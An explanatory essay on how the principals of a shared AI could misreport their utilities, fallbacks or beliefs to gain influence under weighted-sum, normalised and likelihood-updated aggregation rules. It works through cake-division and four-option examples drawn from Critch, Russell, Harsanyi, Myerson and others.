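# Strategic misreporting of beliefs and utilities by the principals of a shared AI

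## How one AI can serve several principals

A shared AI acts for more than one person, firm or state. Economists call these parties its principals, and they rarely want the same things or expect the same things to happen. The AI therefore needs a rule for combining their wishes and expectations into one course of action. If it has to ask the principals what they want and expect, a principal who understands the rule may do better by answering falsely. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies how to build rules for people who hold private information and will use it to their own advantage.

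Some of the interest in shared AI comes from worry that separate AI projects would compete. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considered two nations deciding whether to deploy a very powerful AI together. If they cannot agree on how it would weigh their interests, each may build its own, in a race that leaves less time for safety work. He also gave a more everyday example, in which a couple buy one household robot and give it conflicting commands.

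Language models already face small versions of the problem. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on serving several users at once, with tasks such as resolving conflicting instructions from a chief executive and an engineer. It defined the AI's task as maximising a weighted sum of the users' utilities, within rules on authority and privacy, and found that frontier models often failed to keep stable priorities when users' aims conflicted. Some of the simulated users lied about what they had permission to see, but none could increase their weight in the sum by overstating how much they cared, because the experimenters fixed the weights and utilities in advance.

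### Utilities, priors and efficiency

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome so that the person it describes always prefers the option with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the numbers weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Alice's utilities are 0 for no cake, 20 for half a cake and 30 for a whole one. Since 20 is two thirds of the way from 0 to 30, Alice is indifferent between half a cake for certain and a gamble that gives her a two-thirds chance of the whole cake and otherwise nothing.

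The numbers 5, 205 and 305 represent the same preferences for Alice. The middle one is still two thirds of the way from the lowest to the highest, so she would make the same choices among gambles. In general, if *u* is a correct utility function for someone, so is *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The unit and zero point of a utility scale are therefore conventions. This is harmless when one person decides alone, but it matters when someone adds Alice's numbers to Bob's. Tripling her numbers has the same effect on the sum as tripling her weight, and her choices among gambles don't show which unit is right.

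A principal also has a prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns, before the AI starts, to what the AI will observe and how the AI's actions will turn out. Two principals can differ in their priors, in what they want, or in both, so even principals that want the same thing can disagree about how to get it.

The principals choose between policies, which are complete plans that fix what the AI will do after every possible history of observations and actions. A policy is ex ante Pareto efficient if no other policy is better for one principal and no worse for the rest, with each principal judging by its own prior. "Ex ante" means that they judge before the AI has acted or observed anything. Principals who choose an inefficient policy pass up an improvement that none of them had reason to refuse.

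### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The best-known argument for adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Greaves gives an exact statement of his aggregation theorem. Take a fixed group of people and all the lotteries over some set of outcomes, and suppose that we want an overall ranking of those lotteries for the group. Harsanyi imposed three conditions:

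- The overall ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- Each individual's ranking obeys them too.
- If every individual ranks lottery A at least as high as lottery B, the overall ranking does the same, and it ranks A strictly higher if at least one individual does.

Given these assumptions, the overall ranking must follow the sum of the individuals' expected utilities, each on a suitably chosen scale. The Pareto condition makes the overall value of a lottery depend only on the individuals' expected utilities. Because all of these values are linear in the probabilities, the overall value must be a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities. With the choice of scales expressed as explicit weights, the AI's objective is *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂. The weighted-sum rule maximises this sum with fixed weights, using whatever utilities the principals report.

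Harsanyi meant the theorem as a defence of utilitarianism, but Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that utilities inferred from preferences over gambles need not measure well-being. Greaves thinks the objection is mostly about words. The owners of a shared AI don't need to resolve this dispute, because they need only a Pareto efficient policy, meaning one that cannot be changed to benefit one owner without making another worse off. They must still choose how much weight each owner's utility gets, which the theorem leaves open. Critch points out that a policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob can also be Pareto efficient, but Bob would not agree to it.

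Harsanyi's theorem also assumes, in effect, that the principals share a prior. Everyone ranks the same lotteries, and the probabilities in each lottery are given.

### A bet about a cake

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses a small example to show what goes wrong when the principals' beliefs differ. Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon find a cake and must give it all to Alice, give it all to Bob, or cut it in half. Each of them assigns a utility of 0 to getting no cake, 20 to half and 30 to the whole. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice thinks it is 90% likely to be red and 10% likely to be green, and Bob thinks the reverse.

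Splitting the cake gives each of them a utility of 20. Under a policy that gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Bob also expects 27 given his own beliefs, so both prefer this policy to splitting.

No fixed weights will produce this policy. Let Alice's weight be *r* and Bob's 1 − *r*. Once the robot has seen the cake, giving it all to Alice scores 30*r*, giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and splitting it scores 20. So whatever the colour, the robot splits the cake when *r* is between 1/3 and 2/3, gives it all to Alice when *r* is higher, and gives it all to Bob when *r* is lower. Using the colour to break ties at the boundaries doesn't help. At *r* = 1/3, the tie is between splitting and giving everything to Bob, so Alice never gets more than 20. Likewise, Bob never gets more than 20 at *r* = 2/3.

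The bet yields 30 units of utility in total, whatever the colour, and the split yields 40. If the two principals' scales are comparable, the bet is certain to lower social welfare, the sum of their true utilities. Each expects to gain only because each thinks the other is wrong. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* argues that the Pareto criterion is less compelling in such cases than when beliefs agree, and contrasts them with ordinary trade. If Alice would give two bananas for an apple and Bob would give two apples for a banana, they can swap and both be better off without either being mistaken about anything. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, whom Greaves cites, make the related point that people are sovereign over their tastes, but their empirical beliefs deserve no such deference. These objections to counting the bet as an improvement seem strong to me as a matter of ethics.

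Critch and Russell have in mind two nations bargaining over a joint system, each of which will still judge every proposal by its own expectations.

### How weight comes to follow prediction

The derivation starts from a formal description of each principal's outlook: the possible states of the world, the probability that each of the AI's actions leads from one state to another, the probability of each observation the AI could make in each state, and a utility for every complete history. The principals need to agree only on the possible actions and observations and on the number of steps.

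Suppose that the AI can also draw a random number at the start, use it to choose between two policies, and then follow the chosen one to the end. Plot every policy as a point, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. Randomising makes every point between two attainable points attainable as well, so the points fill a convex polygon. The efficient ones lie on its upper-right boundary, and at each of them some straight line just touches the polygon. In algebra, every Pareto-efficient policy maximises

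*w*₁·E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂·E₂[*U*₂]

for some weights that are not negative and add up to 1. E₁ is the expectation under Alice's prior and E₂ the expectation under Bob's. The converse holds when both weights are positive. With a weight of zero on Bob, a maximising policy may hurt him for no gain to Alice.

If the two share a prior, the expectations merge and Harsanyi's formula returns. If they differ, each expectation breaks up into a sum over the things the AI might observe, and what the AI does after seeing *o* matters only to the terms that contain *o*. After observations *o*, it should therefore choose the action *a* that maximises

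*w*₁·P₁(*o*)·E₁[*U*₁ | *o*, *a*] + *w*₂·P₂(*o*)·E₂[*U*₂ | *o*, *a*].

Here P₁(*o*) is the probability that Alice's prior gave to those observations, taking the AI's own past actions as given. Alice's weight changes from *w*₁ to *w*₁·P₁(*o*), and Bob's changes in the same way. This is the likelihood-updated rule, under which the AI evaluates each action for Alice using Alice's beliefs and for Bob using Bob's, and shifts weight towards whichever of them better predicted its observations.

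If Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5, a red cake changes Alice's weight to 0.45 and Bob's to 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it all to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets the cake. Any starting weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 leads to the same bet. If each had been only 60% sure of the colour, the weights would have moved only to 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would have cut the cake in half. Both would want this, since the bet would then be worth only 18 to each.

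Critch and Russell prove the general result with an imaginary coin whose outcome the AI never sees. With probability *w*₁ it lands on "Alice", which means that the world works as she believes and her utility is the one to maximise. Otherwise it lands on "Bob", and the same holds for his beliefs and utility. A policy that is best for this single decision problem also maximises the weighted sum above. Alice's new share of the weight is exactly the AI's updated probability that the coin landed on "Alice", so the weights shift according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence.

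These shifts compound, so if each of ten successive observations was twice as likely under Alice's prior as under Bob's, the ratio of her weight to his grows by a factor of 1,024. A principal whose prior gave zero probability to something that then happens permanently loses all its weight. Economists had already found a similar effect in markets. Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) showed that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, only discount factors (how much consumers care about the future) and beliefs determine which consumers survive in the long run.

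Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent that follows the rule. It moves around a grid with two kinds of goal square. One principal wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that moves fail 20% of the time. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Each success was 1.25 times as likely under the first principal's prior, so eight successes multiplied the ratio of the first principal's weight to the second's by about six. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed, which reduced the first principal's weight to zero, and the agent went to goal 2.

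The same experiment bears on whether a losing principal would stay in the arrangement. Desai and colleagues ran 100 simulations from each point along the way to estimate what that principal would expect from then on. In the world without slips, the second principal's expectations held up until the agent turned, then fell sharply, which gives a principal in that position a reason to pull out. The experiment illustrates the theorem on one small grid. It did not test what principals would have reported, because the researchers wrote both priors into the agent.

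### The assumption of known priors

All of this depends on an assumption that Critch and Russell call critical, which is that the principals' priors are common knowledge. Each principal knows the others' priors, knows that the others know its own, and so on. Alice knows that Bob expects a green cake, has learned what she thinks she can from that, and still expects a red one. In the NIPS conference's published reviews of the 2018 paper, one referee thought it impractical to assume that the AI knows the players' beliefs, since the players may be unwilling or unable to communicate them precisely. Another thought that rewarding accurate models "eliminates the problem of cheating".

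Critch had been less confident a year earlier. His 2017 paper ends with six open issues, ordered from what he judged easiest to hardest. The easier ones concern the bargain itself. An efficient policy can still leave a principal worse off than its fallback, the result it expects if talks fail. Fixing the weights may also not determine how the gains are divided, because several policies can tie. The next issue is that Bob may have seen things that Alice has not, in which case she may want to trade some of her weight for his evidence before any bets are settled. After that comes the problem that the AI has to learn utilities and priors that nobody can easily write down.

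Honesty is fifth on the list, after the problem of an AI that others can copy or simulate. Critch gives two examples of misreporting. Alice may overstate her fallback so that Bob concedes her a higher starting weight, *w*₁. Players may also misreport their beliefs to exaggerate how much the AI's decisions will affect their utilities. The first lie takes effect before the AI starts, while the second changes the expectations that the AI computes on that player's behalf. Lying can benefit a player under both the weighted-sum rule and the likelihood-updated rule. Critch offers no remedy and refers readers to the literature on incentive compatibility.

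### Honest reports and the revelation principle

In mechanism design, a mechanism is any rule that turns the participants' messages into an outcome. A participant's type is its private information, which for a principal of a shared AI consists of its true utilities and its true prior. A mechanism is direct if each participant's message is just a reported type.

Two main standards of honesty apply to direct mechanisms. A mechanism is strategyproof if no principal can gain by a false report, whatever the others report. It is Bayesian incentive compatible if reporting honestly is best for each principal on average, provided the others are honest and everyone knows the distribution from which the principals' types are drawn. This distribution describes what the other principals are like and is separate from the priors about cakes and slippery floors.

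Roger Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives an example in which a seller gains by misreporting his value to a mediator. The seller values an object at $0 or $80 and a buyer values it at $100 or $20, each with equal probability, and each knows only their own value. The mediator asks for both values and recommends a sale, at the price halfway between them, whenever the buyer's is higher. A seller whose true value is $0 earns $10 or $50 if he reports it honestly, an average of $30. If he claims $80, he loses the sale to the low-value buyer but gets $90 from the high-value one, which raises his average to $45, so he lies.

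Myerson then repairs the plan. If the seller reports $0 and the buyer reports $100, they trade at $50. If only the seller's report is $0, they trade at $20 with probability 5/6, and if only the buyer's report is $100, they trade at $80 with the same probability. The $0 seller now expects $33.33 whether he lies or not, and honesty is an equilibrium. However, one time in twelve, a sale that would have benefited both does not happen. The plan is still not strategyproof, because a $0 seller who found out that the buyer had reported $100 would claim $80, preferring a 5/6 chance of $80 to a certain $50.

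By the revelation principle, any outcome that a mechanism produces in equilibrium can also be produced by asking the principals for their types, with honesty as an equilibrium. This holds even if the original mechanism is an auction or several rounds of negotiation through the AI. Suppose that in an equilibrium of some mechanism, a principal of type *t* sends the message *m*(*t*), honest or not. Now build a direct mechanism that asks for types and, on receiving the report *t*, produces the outcome that *m*(*t*) would have produced. If a principal could gain here by reporting some other type *t*′, it could have gained in the original mechanism by sending *m*(*t*′), so the original would not have been in equilibrium. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, with the same outcomes as before.

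Myerson describes the revelation principle in terms of a trustworthy mediator who lies on everyone's behalf. If every principal would triple its stated utilities under some scheme, an AI can ask for the true ones and triple them itself. So to prove that no procedure can reach some outcome in equilibrium, it is enough to show that no honest direct mechanism can. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the principle in 1973, and several economists, including Myerson, independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium.

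The principle requires a mediator that everyone trusts to apply the announced rule, and here the AI fills that role. It also does not guarantee that the participants will be honest. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) notes, a mechanism with a good equilibrium may also have worse ones, and the participants may end up in one of those.

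## Exaggerating utilities under a weighted sum

Suppose Alice and Bob's AI must choose one of four options. Alice and Bob share a prior, so only their utilities matter, and their weights are equal. The table gives their true utilities, on a scale that makes the two columns comparable.

| Option | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| b | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
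| d | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

If both report honestly, the AI picks b, a compromise that each of them ranks second.

### The race of multipliers

If Alice doubles all her reported utilities, a scores 2.2 and b scores 1.9, so she gets her favourite. Her report still accurately describes every choice she would make.

Bob can double his numbers too, and the AI then picks b again, with a weighted sum of 2.6 against 2.4 for a. He would do better to exaggerate even more. Only the ratio of the two multipliers matters. The AI picks a if Alice's is more than 1.25 times Bob's, c if Bob's is more than twice Alice's, and b in between. Whatever multiplier Bob uses, Alice can get a by using a large enough one, and Bob can get c in the same way, so no pair of multipliers is an equilibrium.

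A ceiling would stop the race. If neither principal could multiply by more than 10, both would multiply by 10 and b would win. But the AI can't see the true scales, so it can only cap the numbers that people report. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2023) analyzes this case in a model where all utilities, true and reported, lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a principal has some weight, but no more than half the total, and their best option is truly worth 0.6 and their worst 0.3. Reporting 1 and 0 instead never hurts, since it can only make the best option more likely to win and the worst less likely. If the others' reports could fall anywhere in the range, it strictly raises the principal's expected utility. Everyone therefore stretches their report to fill the scale, and the AI can no longer tell who had more at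 stake. A later section covers the general impossibility theorem that the paper builds on this result.

People also exaggerate up to the limit when each reports a single number and a committee takes the average. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies players who each want the average to land near a private target. Suppose two players with equal influence report numbers from 0 to 100, and their targets are 60 and 70. Honest reports would average 65. In equilibrium, the player who wants 70 reports 100 and the player who wants 60 reports 20, so the average is 60. Li and colleagues prove that when all targets differ, at most one player reports a number short of the limit in any equilibrium without randomising, and that player gets exactly the average they wanted. Without a limit on reports, this example would have no equilibrium, because the average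 cannot equal both targets.

### Why 2*u* must count the same as *u*

Braverman (2021), in *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money*, remarks that a rule without payments should treat a player with utility *u* the same as one with utility 2*u*, because nothing the players do can distinguish them. The reasoning takes two lines. Hold Bob's report fixed, and let *x* be the outcome if Alice reports *u* and *y* the outcome if she reports 2*u*. Either outcome may be a gamble. If honesty is best for an Alice whose true utility is *u*, then

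*u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*).

If it is also best for an Alice whose true utility is 2*u*, then

2*u*(*y*) ≥ 2*u*(*x*).

Together these give *u*(*x*) = *u*(*y*), so if Alice doubles the scale of her reported utilities, a strategyproof rule can change the outcome only to one she likes equally well. The same argument applies to Bayesian incentive compatibility after averaging over Bob's possible reports.

The argument assumes that Alice can report any utilities without paying. If she had to pay to turn b into a, she would pay up to twice as much if she truly cared twice as much, so her willingness to pay would give information about how much she cares that her reported numbers can't. Later sections discuss such payments. Without them, the AI has to ignore the size of people's numbers and set the scales by some convention to get honest reports.

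### Putting everyone on the same scale

The best-known convention is relative utilitarianism. As defined by Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, it rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them up. In symbols, the AI replaces *u* with

(*u* − min *u*) / (max *u* − min *u*),

so any multiplier or added constant cancels out. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, describe the result without mentioning utility scales. Moving one percentage point of probability from Alice's worst option to her best counts for exactly as much as doing the same for Bob.

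Two other conventions are common. Unit-sum normalisation divides each person's numbers by their total. Variance normalisation subtracts the person's average and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the numbers are spread. In the four-option example, honest reports lead to b under all three conventions.

| Normalisation | Lies it cancels | Lies it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Range (0 to 1) | Multipliers and added constants | Moving the middle options; hiding an extreme one |
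| Unit sum | Multipliers | Claiming to value only one's favourite |
| Variance | Multipliers and added constants | Claiming not to care which of the others wins |

The last two conventions give extra influence to people who seem single-minded. Under unit-sum normalisation, Alice's honest report puts 0.59 on option a, but she can raise this to 1 by claiming to value nothing else. Under variance normalisation, the advantage grows with the number of options. Someone who reports 1 for a favourite and 0 for the other *m* − 1 options puts the favourite *m*/√(*m* − 1) standard deviations ahead of the rest, which is 2.3 with four options and about 10 with a hundred. An honest person whose utilities were evenly spread over a hundred options would have only about 3.4 standard deviations between the best and the worst.

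*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects the reasons researchers give for normalising utilities. One is that it stops people from overshadowing others with enormous numbers. Another is that it is fair, because giving each person a total of 1 to spread over the options resembles giving each person one vote. Aziz also shows that an outcome with the highest normalised sum is Pareto efficient however anyone rescales the utilities afterwards. Owners who want only an efficient policy therefore lose nothing by normalising, as long as the reports are otherwise honest.

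Normalising loses information about who has more at stake. If Alice's life depended on the choice and Bob had only a mild preference, their reports would still cover the same range. *Belief-averaged relative utilitarianism*, a version for people who also disagree about probabilities, uses equal ranges too. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) defends this partly on the grounds that it treats everyone anonymously, and notes that the alternative is to decide how much weight each person deserves, which is a hard ethical problem.

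### Understating the compromise

Suppose that the AI puts every report on a scale from 0 to 1. Alice's true utilities already fit this scale, but she can report b as 0 instead of 0.6. Option a then wins with 1.2, while b falls to 0.7. Any report for b below 0.5 would be enough. The same lie works under unit-sum and variance normalisation.

Unlike a multiplier, this lie misrepresents what Alice would choose. She would rather have b for certain than toss a coin between a and c, but her report implies the opposite. Someone who could actually offer her that choice might detect the lie, but the AI has only her report.

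Bob can't gain in the same way if Alice is honest. Her report gives *a* the maximum utility of 1 and *c* the minimum of 0, so the best he can do for *c* is to tie it with *a*. He prefers *b* to any such tie.

If both report 1 for their favourite and 0 for everything else, a and c tie. A coin toss then gives Alice an expected 0.5 and Bob 0.6, whereas b would have given them 0.6 and 0.7. These reports are not an equilibrium, because either principal can gain by raising their report for b to 1 while the other's reports stay the same. The AI then breaks a three-way tie at random, which gives Alice an expected (1 + 0.6 + 0)/3 = 0.53 if she makes the change, or Bob 0.63 if he does.

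If both raise b to 1, it wins outright with a score of 2. Neither can then do better with any other report, so this is an equilibrium, even though both have falsely claimed to like the compromise as much as their favourite. In another equilibrium, Alice is honest while Bob reports 1 for b and c and 0 for a and d. His exaggeration keeps the compromise winning, because Alice can no longer get more than a three-way tie by understating b.

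Nuñez and Laslier (2010) found in *Overstating* that strategic voters overstate their preferences in equilibrium in large elections with many candidates, but need not do so when there are few voters. According to *Preference Intensity Representation*, two voting rules that add up scores are strategically equivalent in large elections if they allow the same extreme ballots. By that condition, letting a large electorate grade options from 0 to 1 achieves no more than letting them approve or disapprove of each one. Two states sharing an AI are more like the small electorate, where the outcome depends on what each expects the other to report.

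Exaggeration can also leave everyone worse off. In earlier work, Kikuchi and Koriyama studied groups, such as states or parties, that choose between two alternatives by weighted voting. Each group may split its weight to reflect its members' views or put all of it behind one alternative. Putting all of it behind one is never worse for a group, whatever the others do, but when every group does so, all of them are worse off than they could have been.

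Understating a compromise is also risky for someone who doesn't know the other reports. If Bob's figure for a had been 0 instead of 0.2, Alice's lie would have left a and c tied, and she would have expected 0.5 instead of the 0.6 available from b. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) studies this kind of risk in the division of goods, under a rule that normalises each person's values to a fixed sum and gives each good to whoever values it most. With three or more goods, no lie is safe, meaning that any lie that could help might also hurt. Someone who wants only one good, for example, can lie only by moving some of their total to goods they don't want, which makes them less likely to get the one they do. This deters only people who won't lie if it might hurt them, and even they may lie if they know one other person's report, because that can be enough to make a lie safe.

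When the goods are divisible, unlike Alice and Bob's four options, the damage from lying may be limited. *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* (Sobel, 1998) analyses a game in which people report utility functions and the relative utilitarian solution divides the goods. The equilibrium outcomes include those a market would produce if everyone had the same income and bought according to their true utilities. Under some further conditions, these are the only equilibrium outcomes when no one randomises. People lie about their utilities, but the resulting division still treats them roughly as equals.

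### How the menu sets the scale

A range runs from the worst option to the best, so it depends on which options are available. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) uses an example from Pearce with five kindergarten children. Under the first option, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If these are the only two options, normalising gives each child a 1 for the option they prefer and a 0 for the other, so the first option wins by four to one.

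The result changes if the scale covers everything that could conceivably happen, including the death of any of the other four children. A toy is then a tiny part of each of their ranges, while survival is almost all of the fifth child's range, so the cure wins.

This makes lying useful again. With only two options on the scale, nobody can gain from a false report, because they can only misreport which option they prefer. With the longer list, each of the four could claim that having 1,000 toys is as bad as dying, and the extra toy would win again. The AI learns how much the children care only from comparisons with options it won't choose, and they risk nothing by lying about those.

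Alice and Bob could also manipulate the list of options. Suppose Bob proposes a fifth option, e, worth −2 to Alice and 0.5 to him. Alice's range is now three times as wide, so her normalised figures for a, b and c become 1, 0.87 and 0.67. Adding Bob's figures gives totals of 1.2, 1.57 and 1.67, so c wins. Option e scores only 0.5 and was never going to be chosen, but proposing it has the same effect as Bob tripling his own numbers, without a false report.

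Alice could respond by proposing something that is terrible for Bob. She could also lie about e and report it as no worse than c. Her scale would then run from 0 to 1 again and b would win. Range normalisation can therefore give people a reason to hide how bad a disaster would be. Hiding this is safe only while the AI has no other reason to choose the disaster.

Peitler and Schlag show that this dependence on context is hard to avoid. No rule can produce a rational group ranking, respect unanimous preferences and treat people alike while ignoring both the menu and everyone's preferences about options outside it. Normalising over the menu makes the ranking depend on the menu, and normalising over all possible options makes it depend on preferences about options outside the menu. The wider scale would defeat Bob's trick if e had been on the list of possibilities from the start, but someone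 must draw up that list. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who could tailor the context to each case could justify almost any decision. They favour the wider scale for policymaking, because it keeps successive decisions consistent, and the menu for bargaining, because a fair share of the gains should not depend on options that somebody would never accept.

### Overstating the fallback

Overstating a fallback, as Critch feared Alice might, raises a principal's weight directly under Peitler and Schlag's rule for bargaining. The menu contains only options that leave everyone at least as well off as their fallback. From these, the rule chooses the one that maximises the sum of

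(*v* − *f*) / (*m* − *f*)

over the principals, where *v* is a principal's utility from the option, *f* is its fallback and *m* is the most it could get from anything on the menu. Each principal's utility therefore has a weight of 1/(*m* − *f*), and a higher fallback means a higher weight.

Suppose that if Alice and Bob fail to agree, they get d, which is worth 0.1 to her and 0 to him. Alice would never accept c, so a and b are the only serious options. The most Alice can get is 1 and the most Bob can get is 0.7, which gives them weights of 1.11 and 1.43. Option b wins with 1.56 against 1.29 for a.

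If Alice claims that her fallback is worth 0.5, her weight rises to 2. Option a still scores 1.29, but b falls to 1.2, so she gets a. Any claim above 0.44 is enough, because it makes her weight more than 1.25 times Bob's. The same ratio decided the race of multipliers. Under the likelihood-updated rule, a principal who gained a higher starting weight this way would keep that advantage through every later adjustment.

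The same lie works against the Nash bargaining solution, which chooses the option with the largest product of the two gains over the fallbacks. Multiplying all of Alice's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so scaling up utilities doesn't change the choice, even without normalisation. But overstating a fallback can change it. With honest fallbacks, b wins by 0.35 to 0.18, but when Alice claims a fallback of 0.5, a wins by 0.10 to 0.07. In an earlier paper, *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) studied two people who misreport their whole utility functions under a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's, and found that the equal-income market outcomes were again among the equilibria.

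Bob can exaggerate his fallback too. If he claims 0.3, he rules out a, which is worth only 0.2 to him, and b wins even if Alice claims 0.5. But if Alice claims 0.65, she rules out b, so no option satisfies both claims and they are left with d, although both prefer b.

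## Misstating beliefs when accurate predictions earn weight

Under the likelihood-updated rule, a principal's reported prior affects how much weight the principal will have later. Rewarding accurate models prevents some cheating, but not all of it, contrary to what one of the referees quoted earlier thought. Principals care about what the AI does for them, and the most accurate report is often not the one that gets them the most.

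### False priors and false stakes

After observations *o*, the AI maximises *w*₁·P₁(*o*)·E₁[*U*₁ | *o*, *a*] plus the matching expression for Bob. The expectation is itself a sum over the ways things could turn out, so Alice's part of the objective breaks up into one term for each complete history *h*:

*w*₁ · P₁(*h*) · *U*₁(*h*).

Alice affects the AI's choice only through the product of her weight, her probability and her utility for each history. Doubling the probability she assigns to a history therefore has the same effect as doubling her utility from it or her weight in that history.

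Now suppose that her true prior is P but she reports Q, along with her true utilities. Her terms become *w*₁·Q(*h*)·*U*₁(*h*), which is the same as

*w*₁ · P(*h*) · [Q(*h*)/P(*h*)] · *U*₁(*h*).

The AI therefore does exactly what it would have done if Alice had reported her true prior and multiplied her utilities in each history by Q(*h*)/P(*h*). If she is 90% sure that the cake is red and claims to be 50% sure, the AI treats her like someone who is 90% sure but values a whole red cake at 16.7 and a whole green one at 150. The second lie on Critch's list, about beliefs, exaggerates a player's stakes in this way. Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 won't stop it, because the utilities Alice reports are true.

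A false prior is more limited than a false multiplier in one respect. Probabilities must add up to 1, so Alice can raise her stakes in some histories only by lowering them in others.

### Why choices cannot separate the two

Decision theorists know the same identity as the problem of state-dependent utility. It casts doubt on an idea that goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, that we can learn what people believe by watching how they bet. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) illustrates this with two currencies. Suppose someone is indifferent between 10 crowns if it rains and 10 crowns if it stays dry. If crowns are worth the same to them in both cases, they must think rain and dry weather equally likely. But suppose a crown buys one mark if it rains and only half a mark if it stays dry. They are then indifferent between 10 marks if it rains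 and 5 marks if it stays dry. An observer who assumes that marks have constant value will conclude that they put the chance of rain at 1/3. The bets are the same in either currency, so an observer can't tell from them which currency to use.

This does no harm when people decide for themselves, since both descriptions lead to the same choices, but it can matter a great deal to a shared AI that normalises utilities. For example, Alice might think red and green equally likely but enjoy red cake nine times as much. On a scale from 0 to 1, a whole red cake is worth 1 to her and a whole green one 1/9, so her products of probability and utility are 0.5 and 0.056. If she claims to like both colours equally and to be 90% sure of red, her products are 0.9 and 0.1. The ratio is the same, so no bet on the colour, paid in cake, could reveal the lie, but both products are 1.8 times as large. If Bob is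 indifferent to colour and reports a 40% chance of red, the claim gets Alice the whole red cake instead of half.

Separating beliefs from utilities requires information beyond ordinary choices. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, use preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution. If Alice would trade red cake for green one for one when supposing that a fair coin decides the colour, she values the two equally. If she actually demands nine slices of green cake for one of red, the difference must come from her beliefs. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* points out that the hypothetical distribution in their system is arbitrary, so the beliefs derived from it need not be unique. It develops an alternative that avoids this problem.

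Baccelli describes two other responses. Jacques Drèze considered cases where people can influence the event itself. The amount Alice would pay to make red one percentage point more likely depends on how much better off she would be with red, not on how likely she thinks red is. Baccelli argues that choices can sometimes reveal beliefs even without such influence, if people depart from expected utility theory. Robert Nau concluded that we have to take people's word for what they believe. That may be reasonable for a psychologist whose subjects have no reason to lie, but a principal of a shared AI may have a reason, and can falsify answers to hypothetical questions as easily as plain statements of belief.

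### What a prior can buy

In the original cake example, each principal values none, half and all of the cake at 0, 20 and 30. If the principals start with equal weights, the cut-offs in Critch and Russell's proof, at 1/3 and 2/3 of the total weight, can be stated in terms of the probabilities that Alice and Bob reported for the colour the robot sees. Alice gets the whole cake if her probability is more than twice Bob's, nothing if it is less than half of his, and half the cake otherwise.

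Bob's report therefore sets thresholds for Alice. The table gives them in percentage points, of which she has 100 to allocate. She must allocate slightly more than a threshold to pass it, since matching it only produces a tie.

| What Alice gets | If Bob reports 10% red | If Bob reports 45% red |
|---|---|---|
| Half the cake if it is red | 5 | 22.5 |
| All of it if it is red | 20 | 90 |
| Half the cake if it is green | 45 | 27.5 |
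| All of it if it is green | 180 | 110 |

The first case uses the original beliefs, in which Alice is 90% sure the cake is red and Bob honestly reports 10%. If Alice also reports honestly, she gets the whole cake when it is red, though a report of 20% would be enough for that, and she gets nothing when it is green. If she reports 50% instead, she still gets the whole cake when it is red, and she gets half when it is green. Her expected utility rises from 27 to 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, while Bob's falls from 27 to 0.9 × 20 = 18. Any report from Alice between 20% and 55% would have the same result.

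Bob can do this too. If each of them either reports honestly or claims to be 50% sure, their expected utilities are as follows, with Alice's first.

| | Bob honest | Bob reports 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice honest** | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| **Alice reports 50%** | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by lying whatever the other does, yet both expect less utility when both lie than when both are honest. If both report 50%, the robot always cuts the cake in half, so they no longer get the bet that made the likelihood-updated rule attractive to them. Anyone who thought the bet was a bad idea may not mind, since splitting the cake yields more total utility.

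Whether the pair of 50% reports is an equilibrium once other reports are allowed depends on how the robot breaks ties. If Alice claims to be certain of red while Bob reports 50%, her reported probability is exactly twice his, so the robot is indifferent between giving her all of a red cake and giving her half. If it gives her half, she expects 18 and would do better reporting 50%. If it tosses a coin, she expects 0.9 × 25 = 22.5, so she prefers to claim certainty.

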